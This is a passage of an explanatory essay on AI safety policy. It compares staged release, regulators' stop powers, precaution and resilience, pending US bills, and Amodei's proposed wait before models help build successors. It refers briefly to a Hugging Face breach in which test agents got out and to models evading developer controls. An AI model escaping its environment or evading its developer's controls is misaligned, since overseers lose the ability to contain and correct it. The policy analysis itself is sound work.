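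The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training and testing, so staged public release would not have prevented them. A developer can start the stages earlier, for instance by running ten test agents before a thousand. If the last stage is publishing the model's weights, the developer cannot reverse it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### A regulator's power to stop a system

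Unlike a circuit breaker, a regulator can respond to evidence that no program was measuring, such as a complaint from a wiki moderator or a warning from an employee. Officials must still hear about the danger, understand it and have the authority to act. A law can give them that authority, but if it lists the permitted reasons for acting, it can also prevent them from responding to a danger that nobody anticipated.

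A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 takes the second course. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

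The size of the harm is a sensible trigger, but the list of causes removes much of its advantage. An official with good evidence that a model was about to cause a $5 billion loss through a cause not on the list could not use the power. As in California's SB 53, the word "foreseeable" might exclude further cases. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Limits on such a power have a purpose, because an official who could stop any model for any reason could punish a company for its politics.

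A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute thinks such a scheme needs liability for severe harms as a backstop.

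### Resilience and precaution

None of these measures is expected to stop every failure, but they differ in how much they restrict in advance. There are two older arguments about how much restriction is sensible, one for more and one for less.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for fewer restrictions in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished *anticipation*, predicting dangers and preventing them, from *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that people can imagine many more dangers than will ever occur, and that preventing all of them would use up money and block discoveries that would have made people safer. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help even against dangers that nobody predicted. He favoured anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

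Resilience works for the refund desk because the shop can afford a few bad refunds and change its rules once it notices them. But an organisation can only learn from errors if it survives them and recognises them as errors. OpenAI's incident responders learned little from the two months of small errors before the breach.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defended precaution in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013). People cannot list the possibilities they have overlooked, but if they have often been surprised in similar situations, they can infer that their current list of possibilities is probably incomplete too. It may then be reasonable to follow a rule of thumb that avoids options prone to bad surprises, even if those options look better on the outcomes they can list.

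For example, the shop might calculate that giving its agent access to supplier accounts would save $1,000 a month. If each of the last three extensions of the agent's access led to a problem nobody had identified beforehand, the shop has some reason to refuse this one, even though it can't say what would go wrong.

The usual objection is that precaution can also cause unforeseen harm. A delayed system might have found a security flaw or a medicine, and no one can list those losses either. Amodei (2026), who favours slowing down, illustrates the harm delay can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the death of his father from a disease that became curable just a few years later.

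Despite this objection, Grant and Quiggin's rule still works when one option is clearly more prone to bad surprises than the other. Running last month's agent for another month is usually clearly less prone to them, because the shop has already seen how it behaves. It is much less clear whether a country would face fewer bad surprises by pausing AI development while others continue, since no country has tried it. The size of the possible harm should also matter. Wildavsky's trial and error is a good policy for mistakes that a company and its neighbours can survive, and caps and stages help to keep mistakes that small.

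### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, several US proposals would write measures of this kind into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Amodei's plan.

| Proposal | Main trigger | What would happen | Status in early December 2026 |
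|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | A model seems unacceptably dangerous, or capabilities grow too fast | The government could halt it, block its release or limit further growth | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer would need approval first | New Senate bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government judges a model dangerous | The government could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill, not passed |
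| Amodei's plan | A new model is significantly more capable | The developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next model | An essay, without bill text |

The SAFE AI Act depends least on knowing the cause. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service reports that the draft text was released on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her congressional office, Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well, regardless of how the agents got out.

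The draft would also let CAISI set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure than capabilities, but they indicate danger less reliably, because a better training method can produce a stronger model with the same computing power.

The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start around July 2028.

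Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a check of every advanced model before release, even if there were no sign of trouble. The check could still miss a danger that no evaluator thought to test for. A release licence would also not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring government evaluators to test models before internal use too, though a dangerous model could still cause harm during the tests.

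Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

### A wait before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The developer of a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next model. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's plan, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

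A waiting period before a developer can use a new model to help build its successor would limit how often this happens, however fast the research goes. A 90-day wait would allow it at most about four times a year, and a 60-day wait about six times. Progress would not stop, because the developer could keep working with its older models during the wait.

During the wait, people could look for failures before the new model influenced its successor, though waiting would achieve little if nobody searched. Judging by how long Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed, 60 to 90 days would probably be long enough to find some failures but not others. The wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it restricts research on new models and the agents involved were taking a test.

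The rule needs a definition of "significantly more capable". If the legal threshold were a 10% improvement on some test, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that each improved by 9%. Measuring the improvement since the last wait, instead of since the last model, would prevent this. The choice of test would still matter, since a model may improve greatly at something the test does not cover.

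Amodei's plan would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. Parekh reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would help shape rules that its competitors must follow, and large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. The objection is stronger against a licensing scheme than against a wait that applies only to the leaders, since smaller companies could keep working and catch up during the wait. But if the leaders all had to wait, they might compete less with each other.

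*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks made a different objection in September, that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since partly proved him right. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is also adopting a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

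However, a 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require, and it would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that was alone in waiting 90 days could lose most of its lead. Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments, and it can end them at any time.
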